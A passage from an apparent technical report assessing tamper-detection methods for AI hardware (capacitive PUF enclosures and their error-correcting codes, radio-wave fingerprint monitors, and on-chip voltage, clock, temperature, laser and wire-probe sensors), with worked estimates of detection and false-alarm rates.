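Either a hot room or drilling could therefore move a symbol by one, two or three intervals. Wider intervals would keep heat from changing the symbol, but they would also mask more of the drill's effect, and each value would contribute fewer bits to the key.

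### Error correction that also repairs the attack

Some symbols will be wrong at start-up whatever the interval width, so the device needs an error-correcting code. Garb and colleagues use a scheme called fuzzy commitment. At enrolment the manufacturer picks a random secret and encodes it, with some redundancy, as a codeword *C*. If *X* is the list of symbols from the enclosure, the device stores only the difference, *W* = *C* − *X*. At a later start-up it measures a slightly different list *X*′ and computes

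*C*′ = *W* + *X*′ = *C* + (*X*′ − *X*).

The result is the original codeword plus whatever has changed in the enclosure. If the change is small enough, the decoder recovers *C* and with it the secret.

A toy example shows how error correction can hide an attack. Its symbols run from 0 to 7 and wrap around, so 7 + 1 = 0. Let the secret be 5, encoded as 5, 5, 5, and let the enclosure's three symbols be 2, 7 and 4. The device stores the differences, 3, 6 and 1. Next time it measures 2, 7 and 6, adds the stored numbers and gets 5, 5, 7. Two of the three agree, so the decoder returns 5, whether the third symbol changed because the room was warm or because someone had drilled through an electrode.

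In any enclosure that generates its own key, a device that decodes the wrong secret cannot decrypt the rest of its keys, so it raises an alarm and erases them. The error-correcting code must therefore be strong enough to keep a hot day from causing a false alarm, but not so strong that it also corrects the changes caused by drilling and gives the intruder the key.

Immler and colleagues estimated that, with their intervals, heat typically left fewer than three to five symbols wrong, while an unrepaired hole left at least 23 wrong. Those cases are easy to tell apart, but when the researchers restored the severed connections, a 5 mm hole left 18 values destroyed and a 0.3 mm hole only 8. A code for this cover would have to correct five errors and fail at eight. They also point out that an intruder would prefer to work at the enrolment temperature, because heat then uses up none of the code's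 capacity, leaving all of it to correct the damage.

Even if the code fails at eight values, the protection is weak. Immler and colleagues estimate that each value contributes at least 3.46 bits that an attacker has to guess, so eight values come to about 28 bits, or roughly 200 million guesses. They concede that this is computationally feasible, assuming the intruder can extract the remaining measurements through such a small hole.

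Full capacitance, which the differential measurement discards, did reveal the repaired holes. The same circuit can measure it for each of the 256 pairings, and it treats any pairing that strays more than 15% from the current average as a sign of tampering. Heat moves all the pairings roughly together, so comparing them with the average cancels most of its effect. This check would have raised an alarm for both repaired covers. However, it relies on software to decide whether tampering has occurred. An intruder might be able to disable that software, but doing so would not restore a key that the enclosure can no longer produce.

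### Codes that tell small changes from damage

One way out of the dilemma is to correct errors according to their size. In *New Insights to Key Derivation for Tamper-Evident Physical Unclonable Functions*, Immler and Uppund (2019) proposed a code that, unlike an ordinary code, takes into account how many intervals a symbol has moved. This limited-magnitude code corrects a shift into a neighbouring interval but leaves larger jumps uncorrected. They report over 21% more usable secret bits than earlier schemes with equal-width intervals.

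With 500-point intervals, such a code would correct a heat shift of 700 points and leave a drill shift of 4,000 uncorrected, as it should. But it would also leave the 1,500-point heat shift uncorrected, and it would correct drill damage wherever a value had moved by only 500 or 600 points. These errors occur because the code separates heat from drilling only by the size of the shift, and the two can cause shifts of similar size.

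Garb and colleagues wanted a code that also accounts for the pattern of damage. They borrowed the idea from the wiretap channel, a problem Wyner studied in 1975. A sender transmits to a receiver over a noisy line while an eavesdropper listens over a noisier one. With the right code, only the receiver can decode the message. In the enclosure, the message is the secret chosen at enrolment, the receiver is the intact device at a later start-up, and the eavesdropper is the same device after someone has drilled into it, which adds noise.

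Their construction uses a polar code, which combines the 128 symbols so that some positions in the message become very reliable and others almost useless. They simulated 100,000 sets of readings with noise and heat, and did the same for drilled covers, to find how often each position would decode wrongly in each case. Positions that are unreliable even with an intact enclosure hold a fixed value, known in advance. Positions that stay readable after drilling hold random filler. The secret goes into the positions that are readable when the enclosure is intact but mostly unreadable after drilling.

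In the researchers' preferred version, each value falls into one of eight intervals, which gives three bits. Of the 128 positions, 102 are reliable in an intact enclosure, giving the reported 306-bit secret. But 22 of those 102 remain reliable after drilling and contain only filler, so the actual secret has 80 positions, or 240 bits. The researchers estimate that an intruder would still face 100 bits of uncertainty about those 240.

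Greater reliability means less security here. The intruder's uncertainty is 163 bits if the designer accepts positions that decode wrongly up to 5% of the time, but 100 bits if the designer demands an error rate of one in a million. At that setting, in simulations at 20 °C, the reconstructed secret was wrong in one to four start-ups per million, depending on the decoder.

This is a good rate for one small device. A rack the size of the one in the previous section, with 9.4 square metres of surface, would need about 480 covers as large as COVER. If each failed once in a million start-ups, at least one cover in the rack would fail about once in 2,000 start-ups.

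The eight intervals can also hide large changes. Garb and colleagues set the boundaries so that every symbol is equally likely, which keeps the stored data from making some secrets more likely than others. Since most values lie near zero, the intervals there are narrow, about 700 points each. The two outermost intervals, which hold a quarter of all values, run from roughly 2,600 points to the end of the scale, so a value there can move by thousands of points without changing its symbol.

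COVER is designed for temperatures from 5 to 35 °C, a narrower range than the researchers measured. That range suits a bank's security module better than an AI server. COVER also isn't built for the cooling that Petrie and Aarne include among their design goals. It encloses its heatsink, and the measurement works only if its copper shield stays in place and grounded, so cutting openings for coolant would not be simple.

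### How many values a secure key needs

Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, analyzed what any code could achieve with such an enclosure. Their analysis contradicts the figure of 100 bits. A hole destroys 23 values of three bits each, so the intruder lacks 23 × 3 = 69 bits of information. No code can increase that uncertainty, and they expect the real figure to be noticeably lower once they account for the polar code's fixed positions and for leakage through the stored data.

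Their count assumes that the intruder knows which values are missing and reads the other 105 as well as the owner can. It may understate COVER's security, since unrepaired holes disturbed more than 23 values. But the repaired 0.3 mm hole disturbed only eight, or 24 bits at three bits each. So 69 bits seems a better estimate than 100 for an intruder who makes one clean hole, and it may be too high for one who can repair the hole. Either way, it is well below the 120 bits that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency recommends.

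They also calculated that, if the stored data leak no information about the secret, an enclosure needs at least 389 values to reach 100 bits with one failed start-up in a million. That is about three times as many as COVER has. For 128 bits with eight intervals, the minimum is 459.

For this kind of enclosure, protecting against an intruder who does less damage raises the minimum much more than avoiding false alarms caused by noise does. Making failed start-ups a thousand times rarer raises it only from 459 to 539, but if the hole destroys 10% of the values instead of 18%, it rises to 850.

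Maringer and Hiller also proved that 1,399 values are enough for 128 bits, with only four intervals. The true requirement lies between the minimum and this number, because a minimum doesn't show that a design with so few values exists. The 1,399 values would suffice even against an intruder who can take unlimited analogue readings and average away all the noise, if getting such access destroys 36% of the values. Maringer and Hiller chose that percentage by doubling the 18% and do not claim to have established it.

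Enlarging the cover and adding electrodes is not enough, because a hole then destroys a smaller share of the values. With *N* electrodes in each layer there are *N*²/2 values, and a hole that severs one electrode per layer destroys about 1.5*N* of them, or a share of 3/*N*. With 54 electrodes per layer, a hole would destroy fewer than 6% of the 1,458 values, and the requirement would rise again. Finer lines avoid this because the same hole cuts several electrodes at once. Maringer and Hiller suggest shrinking the features for this reason, although finer lines also break more easily in manufacture.

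Their analysis covers only measurement noise. They assume that compensation can remove most of the effect of heat, so a real enclosure would presumably need a larger reserve. Neither their bounds nor the wiretap code applies to very small holes. Garb and colleagues designed for holes 250 to 300 µm in diameter and leave smaller ones to other countermeasures, such as a thicker casing, because a hole that cuts nothing may leave the key intact.

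### While the machine is running

The protection described so far works only while the device is switched off. Once the device has started, the key is in memory, and drilling through the enclosure does not remove it. A running device therefore needs a trigger to detect the damage and erase the key.

Measuring all 128 values once takes 50 milliseconds in Garb and colleagues' account. A processor running at 1 GHz completes 50 million cycles in that time, which is ample for reading out a key. Immler and colleagues therefore alternate the capacitance measurement with a much faster check for broken and shorted electrodes. They also compare each new value γ(*t*) with two earlier ones:

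|γ(*t*) − γ(0)| < *p* and |γ(*t*) − γ(*t* − 1)| < *q*,

where γ(0) is the value at start-up and γ(*t* − 1) the previous reading. If either condition fails, the device erases its secrets.

The limit *q* distinguishes drilling from heat by the speed of the change, which the key cannot use. A cover that drifts by 1,500 points while the machine warms up over ten minutes moves by only about an eighth of a point between readings, whereas a drill can sever an electrode between two readings. Damage that develops slowly stays below *q*, so *p* has to catch it, but *p* must also allow for changes caused by heat.

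Immler and colleagues say that both limits need tuning to the application. They give no false alarm rates, but their noise figures allow an estimate of *q*. The difference between two single readings has a standard deviation of 129 × √2, or about 182 points. At 20 readings a second, the device makes 2,560 comparisons every second and about 80 billion a year. To limit false alarms from noise to one a year, *q* would have to be about 6.8 standard deviations, or 1,240 points, if the noise stays normally distributed that far out. That limit would miss a hole that moves a value by 500 points. Averaging ten readings reduces *q* to about 360 points, which is low enough to detect the hole, but each full measurement then takes almost 0.4 seconds.

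## Sensing a whole server with radio waves: fans, load and a needle

A mesh has to cover the whole enclosure, and for a rack that means kilometres of fine copper. Radio waves fill a closed metal case without any wiring in the walls. *Anti-Tamper Radio* describes a detector that uses them, with one antenna inside the case to transmit and another to receive. The waves arrive both directly and after bouncing off walls, circuit boards and cables, and the copies reinforce or cancel each other depending on the frequency. The strength received at each frequency therefore depends on everything in the case, so inserting a metal needle changes the pattern across frequencies.

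Like Götte and Scheuermann's mesh circuit, the monitor compares each new fingerprint with a reference, which it records when the owner sets up the machine. The monitor needs a battery because the researchers treat any loss of power as a loss of integrity.

The owner can add the antennas to an existing server. They can also open the case for a repair and then record a new reference, whereas opening a mesh usually destroys it. But if someone has secretly altered the server, the new reference will treat that alteration as normal, so it matters who is allowed to record one.

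### One number for the whole fingerprint

Let *a* be the strength of the signal at one frequency now, and *b* its strength at the same frequency in the reference. The researchers define the distance between them as

*d* = 1 − 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²),

which is the same as (*a* − *b*)²/(*a*² + *b*²). It is 0 when the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 when one is much larger than the other. The division is there because some frequencies arrive far more strongly than others, and without it they would swamp the rest.

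The mean normalized deviation (MND) is the average of these distances over all *L* frequencies:

MND = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_L)/*L*.

The MND measures how much the fingerprint has changed relative to its strength. If the signal becomes 10% stronger at every frequency, the MND is 0.01/2.21, or about 0.0045. If it becomes 1% stronger, the MND is about 0.00005, because the formula squares the difference.

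The MND doesn't record which frequencies changed or in which direction, so a fan and a needle that change the fingerprint by the same total amount produce the same MND.

### A robot with a needle

To make intrusions repeatable, the researchers mounted a needle on a robot that could position it to within a hundredth of a millimetre. They drilled a grid of 2.5 mm holes in the lids of two enclosures, an empty aluminium box and a working server, and the robot lowered the needle through one hole at a time. For most tests, they used a laboratory instrument called a vector network analyser to measure the radio signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz.

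They began with the empty box, which measured 60 by 31 by 11 cm. The robot lowered a needle 0.3 mm thick in 4 mm steps through 84 of the holes. The average reading stayed at the noise level until the needle was about 10 mm deep, then rose roughly in proportion to the depth.

The needle has little effect near the lid because the waves are weak close to a metal wall. As a common rule of thumb, a detector may sense very little within a quarter of a wavelength of the wall, which is nearly 4 cm at 2 GHz but only 8 mm at 9 GHz.

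Thicker needles were easier to detect. At 21 holes along the line between the antennas, the reading grew roughly in proportion to the needle's diameter, from 0.1 to 2 mm. Even the 0.1 mm needle, about as thick as a hair, was detectable at a depth of 16 mm. When the robot made the same movements without a needle, the reading stayed within the noise, so the needle had caused the change.

Those 21 holes were probably in favourable positions. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Radio waves for the detection of hardware tampering* (2022), a press article about the work, says that the 0.1 mm needle was not detectable in every position and that needles close to the receiving antenna were the easiest to detect. The article also says that the result for the 0.3 mm needle at a depth of 1 cm came from a running computer, but the researchers obtained it in the empty box.

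### Why a full case is harder than an empty one

Radio waves echo inside an empty metal box, crossing it many times before fading, and they may meet the needle on each crossing. Circuit boards and plastic parts absorb the waves sooner. The researchers measured how widely the echoes spread out in time (the delay spread) in the server and in three versions of the box. The last column below converts the delay spread into the distance a radio wave travels in that time.

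| Enclosure | Delay spread | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 68.9 ns | 20.7 m |
| Box with a computer mainboard | 9.1 ns | 2.7 m |
| Box with a radio-absorbing mat | 3.5 ns | 1.0 m |
| Server, switched off | 3.6 ns | 1.1 m |

The absorbing mat made the box about as quiet as the server. The researchers then inserted a 0.3 mm needle 45 mm deep into each of the 416 holes. The needle's effect was much smaller than in the empty box, but they could still detect it at every hole.

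The server weakened the effect further. The maps in *Anti-Tamper Radio* show an MND of up to roughly 0.03 for the 0.3 mm needle in the empty box. In the server, a needle three times as thick at a similar depth produced only about 0.005, even with the fans off.

The server also had areas that the waves hardly reached. Its lid had 636 holes, but parts inside blocked the needle from all but 170 of them. Some of these lay over a region that metal parts shielded from the antennas, where the needle barely changed the reading. The researchers ran their remaining tests on 117 holes in the well-covered region. They noted that protecting the rest would take more antennas. They also expected the underside of the mainboard to be poorly covered, since it sits close to the bottom of the case.

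### How fans and load move the reading

The researchers distinguish measurement noise from environmental noise. Measurement noise varies randomly around zero, so they reduced it by averaging ten readings. Environmental noise comes from real physical changes, such as turning fans, vibration and parts that expand as they warm up. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a case that has been warm for an hour, because all ten readings are taken within a few seconds.

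They recorded a reference with the server unplugged, then took readings for about five hours. The MND jumped when they plugged the server in, which started the power supply fans, and again when they booted it, which started the main fans. Within each state, the MND was fairly stable. When the server returned to idling after heavy computation, the MND moved back towards its starting value. The MND can therefore fall as well as rise during ordinary use, so designers of a detector cannot assume that benign changes only accumulate slowly.

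For the main test, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm over ten days. Meanwhile, the load on the processors alternated between 0% and 100% about every three hours, and their temperature varied by more than 20 °C. The readings rose and fell with the load whether or not the needle was inserted.

The formula explains why the two move together. Suppose heat changes the signal at some frequency by a small fraction *h*, and the needle changes it by *n*. The distance is then about

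(*h* + *n*)²/2 = *h*²/2 + *n*²/2 + *hn*.

If heat and the needle affect the frequencies in unrelated ways, the product *hn* is positive at some frequencies and negative at others, so it largely cancels out in the average. The MND is then roughly the sum of the contributions from heat and the needle.

Suppose full load alone produces a reading of 0.002, a needle alone 0.0015, and both together 0.0035. The threshold has to be above 0.002 to avoid false alarms, so the monitor catches the needle when the server is busy but misses it when the server is idle. As with the capacitance cover, an intruder is most likely to go undetected when conditions match those at enrolment.

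### Discarding the frequencies that vary most

At most holes, the needle readings were already distinguishable from normal operation, but the two ranges overlapped. The researchers reduced the overlap by looking at each frequency separately. Load changes strongly disturbed some frequencies, especially at the bottom of the band and around 6.5 GHz, but barely affected others. At one hole they examined in detail, the needle mainly affected different frequencies than the load did.

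They therefore added a set-up phase before the attacks began. They took 300 legitimate readings while varying the processor load at random, and recorded the largest distance from the reference at each frequency, α = max(*d*). They then discarded the 30% of frequencies with the largest α, leaving 350 of the 500. The monitor computes the MND from only those 350.

The selection uses no information about attacks, so a manufacturer could set up each server without sticking needles into it. But the monitor also loses any changes a needle would cause at the frequencies it discards. The detailed comparison of needle and load covered only one hole, though results from the other holes suggest that this loss was small. The 300 readings take at most about 13 minutes, which is too short to find frequencies that drift over months as parts age.

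With this selection, the two ranges overlapped only slightly, at certain times in the ten days. The researchers set the threshold just high enough that no legitimate reading exceeded it. At that threshold, the laboratory analyser detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes, or 97 to 99%. The number varied because the readings drifted.

The analyser is bulky and expensive, so the researchers repeated the measurement during the same ten days with two ultra-wideband radio chips that cost less than $5 each. These chips send short pulses and record how strong the echoes are at different delays, which gives much the same information as signal strength at different frequencies. With no false alarms, the chips detected the needle at 90 to 108 holes, or 77 to 92%.

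### How far these detection rates can be trusted

The percentages apply only to the region that the antennas covered well. If the detector missed the needle at every hole outside that region, the detection rate across all 170 usable holes would be 67 to 68% with the analyser and 53 to 64% with the cheap chips. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, since a needle in the shielded region may sometimes be detected.

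Whether the needle is missed also depends on which hole it enters. The researchers tracked three holes for all ten days, and how easily the needle could be detected at each one stayed about the same. A hole where the needle barely registers one day is likely to be just as weak a few days later, so taking more readings there helps little. Placing the antennas near the parts that most need protection, as Ruhr-Universität Bochum recommends, should help more.

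The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the ten days of readings. Even with a threshold fixed beforehand, a detector that averages one false alarm a month would have a 72% chance of raising none in ten days. At that rate, a cluster of 2,000 servers would produce about 67 false alarms a day.

The radio method is also slow. One reading took 250 milliseconds with the analyser and 700 with the cheap chips, so averaging ten readings takes 2.5 or 7 seconds. The researchers had not tried to make either system fast. But even a single reading from the analyser takes five times as long as a full measurement of the capacitance cover, which was already slow enough for an intruder to read out a key.

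The simplified test attack was harder to detect than a real one in some ways and easier in others. The needle went through existing holes, but a real intruder would probably have to drill into a running machine, which might set off the alarm before any needle went in. The needle was also always metal. Changing its electrical connection made no difference, but the researchers did not test materials that hardly reflect or absorb radio waves, which they list among the cases that need study. The detector senses changes in the radio field, so an object that barely disturbs the field could go unnoticed however deep it reaches. The measuring equipment also stood outside the case, while a real product would need it inside, where it can protect itself.

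Outside interference seems less of a problem. The researchers ran their tests in a busy office building full of wireless traffic and had no trouble from it. They argue that deliberate jamming gains an attacker nothing, because it triggers the alarm. That is true of a thief who wants the keys, but a saboteur may want to trigger the alarm so that a rival's chips disable themselves.

The server was a Dell PowerEdge 2850, a fan-cooled model from the mid-2000s that is 9 cm high. A liquid-cooled AI rack has fewer fans, which would reduce one of the main disturbances. But water absorbs microwaves, so coolant hoses would shorten the echoes, and air bubbles in a plastic hose could change the reading. AI servers are also often thinner. In a tray 4.4 cm high, every point is within 2.2 cm of the top or bottom, which is less than a quarter of a wavelength at frequencies below about 3.4 GHz.

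Higher frequencies would make that weak layer thinner, and the researchers suggest trying radios above 20 GHz, which are becoming cheap. But higher frequencies are also more sensitive to small movements, including those of fans and boards expanding in the heat.

### Reflectors that change the fingerprint

If the reference is fixed, an attacker might supply the expected signal from another source, as with a mesh line that has a fixed voltage. One defence is to keep changing the reflections inside the enclosure, so that the expected signal changes too.

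*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the scale of a room. The aim was to let an inspector check remotely that nobody has disturbed stored nuclear warheads. The researchers placed 20 motorized mirrors, each with 200 possible positions, in a steel container six metres long. On the first visit, the inspector records the fingerprints for a secret list of mirror settings. Later, the inspector sends one of these settings to the site, and the host has to return the matching fingerprint within a short time.

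The container held empty steel drums. Over four weeks, readings for the same setting varied much less than readings for different settings. Moving a drum by about a millimetre changed the fingerprint by more than three standard deviations beyond its ordinary variation. The researchers also trained neural networks to predict the fingerprints, but with 16 or 20 mirrors and about a million recorded examples, the predictions were not accurate enough to pass. They estimate that forging the fingerprint with 20 mirrors would take about 11 million examples, or eight weeks of uninterrupted measuring. The drums produced no heat and had no fans, so the container had far less heat and movement to disturb the readings than a server would.

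Motorized mirrors would not fit in a computer. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a flat panel of 64 small elements whose reflections a controller can change electronically. If each element has only two settings, the panel can form 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 billion billion. The researchers put the panel in a desktop PC and tested it with a 0.3 mm needle at 250 positions.

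With the panel, the detector needs a narrower range of frequencies. In the original design, each frequency gives a different view of the interior, and several gigahertz of bandwidth provide enough views. Such a wide band is awkward for a commercial product because regulators restrict who may transmit on which frequencies. With the panel, each pattern gives a different view even at the same frequency. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues needed as little as 20 MHz, the width of an ordinary Wi-Fi channel.

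The panel also helps with noise. A turning fan disturbs the waves that pass near it, and each pattern on the panel sends the waves along a different mixture of paths, so some patterns are less sensitive to the fan than others. The researchers compared error rates with the PC's fans on and off, and found that the panel made detection more robust to fan movement. The older method of discarding frequencies could only choose among the reflections that the case produced, whereas a panel can create new ones.

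Changing the patterns also made the detector harder to fool with manipulated signals, because a signal forged to fit one pattern won't fit the next. But the monitor needs a reference for every pattern it uses, and heat and ageing shift all of them.

The researchers have not yet combined protection against forged signals with noise reduction in one detector. The two aims may conflict somewhat, because using as many patterns as possible makes the detector less predictable, while using only the quiet ones reduces noise. There are so many patterns that a designer could probably find enough quiet ones to keep the detector unpredictable. The more serious gap is that the researchers did not test stability over time. In the original server, load cycles and slow drift only became visible over hours and days.

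Independent tests would also help, because Zenger and Paar co-wrote all three studies and Zenger works at PHYSEC, which already sells this kind of monitoring.

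## Sensors on the chip itself: voltage, clock, temperature, light and touch

A mesh or a radio monitor guards the space around a chip. Designers can also build sensors into the chip itself to detect attacks that come through its power and clock connections or that begin after an intruder has got inside the enclosure. Most of these sensors measure operating conditions, such as voltage and temperature, that change constantly in ordinary use.

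### Voltage and clock monitors

Many on-chip sensors detect glitches, brief disturbances that make a chip malfunction. A chip calculates in steps set by its clock. At each tick, small memory cells called registers store whatever results have arrived. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, so if the supply dips just before a tick, some results arrive late and the registers store wrong values. A clock tick that comes too early has the same effect. One wrong value may make a processor skip the instruction that rejects unsigned firmware.

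The usual voltage sensor is an analogue-to-digital converter, which reports the supply voltage as a number. On many chips it takes at most about a million readings a second, so a dip lasting a few nanoseconds will probably fall between two readings. Detecting it requires a circuit that responds directly to the change in voltage.

Ray, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *A 54µW Design-Agnostic Clock, Voltage, and EM-Pulse Fault-Injection Attack Detection*, built a voltage detector on a test chip. It amplifies rapid changes in the supply voltage and raises a flag when the result crosses an adjustable threshold. They tested it on a supply of about one volt, with dips of 100 to 300 millivolts lasting 0.4 to 8 nanoseconds (ns). It could raise the flag 0.9 ns after a dip began, which is less than one clock cycle on a chip running at 1 GHz.

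Their clock detector measures time instead. It builds up a voltage for as long as the clock signal stays high and checks that the final voltage lies between two limits. A second copy does the same for the low half of the cycle. The detector missed some types of clock glitch completely at certain widths, but none at the widths most likely to disturb the encryption circuit beside it.

Ordinary operation can produce the same readings as an attack. The supply voltage dips when a chip suddenly does more work, and processors change their own clock frequency to save power or limit heat. The encryption circuit on the test chip used at most 0.85 milliwatts. An Nvidia H100 uses up to 700 watts, about 800,000 times as much, so the tests are weak evidence about false alarms on an accelerator.

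### How readings drift with age and heat

Some sensors infer the voltage from the speed of the chip's logic. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates that keeps reversing its own input, and its frequency falls when the gates slow down. A time-to-digital converter (TDC) sends a signal down a chain of small delays and counts how many it gets through before the next clock tick. Both are small enough to put in many places on a chip. But Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *NonSense* that heat and age also change the speed of the gates, so a changed reading doesn't show what physically caused it or whether the chip is under attack.

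One study measured how far a ring oscillator and a time-to-digital converter (TDC) drift with age on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. To speed up ageing, the researchers ran the chip for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above its normal voltage. They took all readings at 25 °C. The ring oscillator slowed by 2.6%, from 202.3 to 197 MHz. If speed is roughly proportional to voltage, a supply 26 mV too low would cause the same slowdown. The TDC's count fell by 44%, from 58.0 to 32.4. A TDC reports how far a signal travels along a chain of delay elements in a fixed time, so a small delay before the signal enters the chain can remove a large part of the count.

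More than three-quarters of each change came in the first 100 hours. A threshold set on a new chip would therefore be wrong early in the chip's life, and a manufacturer could avoid much of the error by running each chip for a while before setting the threshold. The experiment tested a single board under unusual stress, so the hours do not translate directly into years of service.

The chip's built-in temperature sensor fared worse. Its reading rose by 6 °C in the first 14 hours, though Cetin and colleagues could not tell whether the sensor had drifted or the chip was running hotter. From the 36-hour check onwards, it returned a value corresponding to absolute zero (−273.15 °C). They observed no alarm. A trigger that checks only for overheating would miss the broken sensor, while one that also checks for freezing would raise a false alarm.

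Each sensor would need its own temperature correction, which the manufacturer would have to measure. When the researchers spread 79 TDCs over another FPGA and varied the temperature from 0 to 80 °C, heat slowed the logic in some places and sped it up in others, so a single correction for the whole chip would make some sensors less accurate.

### Temperature, and how fast it changes

Cold is a threat because memory keeps its contents longer at low temperatures. According to *Tamper Resistance*, static memory below about −20 °C can hold data for several seconds without power, so cutting the power does not guarantee that the keys are gone. Extreme heat or cold can also cause errors, much as a voltage glitch does. The simplest temperature alarm fires outside a fixed range, so it can give a false alarm when a parcel in an aircraft hold gets as cold as a chip under attack.

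The speed of a temperature change gives some extra evidence of an attack. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) describes a monitor that keeps adjusting its own delays to follow gradual changes. It detected rapid cooling from 25 to −11 °C with freeze spray and rapid heating from 25 to 122 °C with hot air. It raised no alarm when a test chamber took the chip from −40 to 125 °C at a normal environmental pace, though this range was wider than in either attack. An attacker who cools the chip slowly might also avoid an alarm, so a designer would still want a fixed temperature limit.

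### Why AI accelerators are a hard place for these sensors

During training, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by 80% within milliseconds when a pause begins. These drops come every few seconds, and less predictable ones occur when the software saves its progress or a machine fails.

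For a chip that draws 700 watts, 80% of its power is 560 watts. A processor runs at about one volt, so its current could change by as much as 560 amps, though the actual change is smaller because memory and other parts use some of the power. Li and Li (2025), in *AI Load Dynamics*, used an oscilloscope to measure similar swings on an RTX 4090, a gaming card. While it trained a small language model, the current into the card moved between almost nothing and 25 to 30 amps. The card receives that current at 12 volts, so the current at the processor's lower voltage would be roughly ten times as large.

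| Disturbance | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Supply glitches tested by Ray and colleagues | 100–300 mV | 0.4–8 ns |
| H100 pausing between training steps (Jensen and colleagues) | 80% of its power | Milliseconds |
| RTX 4090 saving or stopping a training run (Li and Li) | 25–30 amps to almost none | Milliseconds |
| RTX 4090 starting to answer a request (Li and Li) | Up to 20–25 amps | Under 200 milliseconds |

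The workload swings can be as large as a glitch once they reach the supply voltage. If the path from the voltage regulator to the silicon has a resistance of 0.2 milliohms, a change of 500 amps shifts the voltage by

500 A × 0.0002 Ω = 0.1 V,

or 100 mV, which equals the shallowest glitch in the tests. But a change that takes one millisecond is 125,000 times slower than an 8 ns glitch. A detector that responds only to rapid changes should ignore it easily, while one with a fixed voltage limit may not.

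The main difficulty is much faster dips, which can last about as long as a glitch. When thousands of arithmetic units start work together, the current through the silicon can jump within nanoseconds, and the voltage dips until nearby capacitors supply the extra charge. The GPU measurements in the table were taken outside the chip, where capacitors have already smoothed these dips away. They show how often the load changes abruptly, but a designer would need measurements on the silicon itself to choose a threshold.

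Load changes are so frequent that a detector needs a very low false-alarm rate. If each of 16,000 GPUs pauses every five seconds, a 54-day training run contains about 15 billion pauses across all the GPUs. A detector that mistook one pause in a billion for an attack would give 15 false alarms. Switching the detector off during each pause would avoid these false alarms but give an attacker a regular opportunity to act undetected.

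Expected power levels are also an unreliable guide. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) found that an H100 averaged 38% of its rated power on smaller workloads but peaked at 140% on larger models, so even a reading well above the rating can be normal. Comparing machines helps only partly. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) found that while eight servers trained a 70-billion-parameter model, power dropped regularly on all of them together, but it also dropped on individual servers separately, probably while they waited for data from the others.

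The die's temperature lags behind changes in current. A silicon die of 800 square millimetres needs about one joule to warm by a degree. If its power fell by 560 watts while the cooler kept removing heat at the old rate, the die would at first cool by about half a degree per millisecond. If the die normally runs 0.05 °C hotter than the coolant for every watt, a long enough pause would bring it 28 °C closer to the coolant's temperature, not much less than the 36 °C drop in the freeze-spray test.

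The end of a training step could therefore set off a rate-of-change alarm meant to detect freeze spray. Measuring the coolant temperature as well would help because, unlike freeze spray, a pause in computation cannot make the die colder than its coolant. This comparison is useful only while the machine is running, because a chip in transit or storage has no coolant.

Data centres have their own reason to reduce the swings, which can destabilize the electricity grid. The system that Jensen and colleagues built puts filters and a battery between the rack and the grid, so the chips still draw power as abruptly as before. Another method runs unnecessary calculations on idle GPUs to keep their power draw up. This wastes energy, but it is better for an on-chip detector because it reduces the power swings in the chip itself.

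### Light, lasers and electromagnetic pulses

A light detector is a small photodiode or similar circuit that produces a current when light reaches it. The inside of a sealed chip package is dark, so light there is strong evidence that someone has opened the package. Light inside a server is weaker evidence of an attack, because indicator lamps and optical cables produce light and a technician who opens the lid lets in more.

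Detecting a laser on the chip is harder because the spot can be as small as a few micrometres, and a photodiode some distance away may receive none of the light. Silicon is also nearly transparent to longer infrared wavelengths, so an ordinary silicon photodiode hardly responds to them. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) suggests spreading temperature sensors over the chip to detect the local heat from a laser beam. The sensors would have to work without the main clock, because stopping it would otherwise switch them off.

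The local heat is small compared with what an accelerator produces. In a thick piece of silicon, a beam that deposits a power *P* as heat raises the temperature at a distance *r* by about

Δ*T* = *P*/(2π*kr*),

where *k* is the thermal conductivity, about 120 watts per metre per degree in warm silicon. For 10 milliwatts, the rise is 0.13 °C at a distance of a tenth of a millimetre and a tenth of that at one millimetre. Sensors every 0.2 mm would leave no point more than about 0.14 mm from one, but an 800-square-millimetre chip would need 20,000 of them. They would also have to find a difference of a tenth of a degree while the workload moved the temperature by many degrees. On a small, cool security chip this might work well. On an accelerator it would probably need the workload to stop first.

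An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil near the chip can cause errors without electrical contact. Ray and colleagues detected such pulses by the dips they caused in the supply voltage. One pulse produced three dips, including one 238 mV deep and 50 ns long. Static discharge and switching power supplies can cause similar dips. The method also works only if the pulse disturbs the supply where the detector is. Each detector occupies only 1,500 square micrometres, so a thousand would fit in 0.2% of a large accelerator's area. Using more detectors would catch more local pulses, but each one could also raise false alarms.

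### Detecting a probe on a wire

An intruder can read data passing between two chips by placing a metal probe on one of the wires. The probe adds capacitance, so the wire takes longer to charge and each change in the signal arrives slightly later. *PACTOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for this kind of attack on a chip-to-chip connection with four channels, each carrying 2.5 billion bits a second.

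The effect can be estimated by treating the wire as a capacitor *C* that the sending chip charges through a resistance *R*. The voltage reaches half its final value after a time

*t* = 0.69*RC*.

Suppose *R* is 50 ohms, the wire has a capacitance of 5 picofarads, and a probe adds 0.5 picofarads. Heat generally weakens the transistors that drive the wire, so let *R* rise by 10% when the chip is hot and fall by 10% when it is cold.

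| Chip | Delay without a probe | Delay with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 155 ps | 171 ps |
| Normal | 173 ps | 190 ps |
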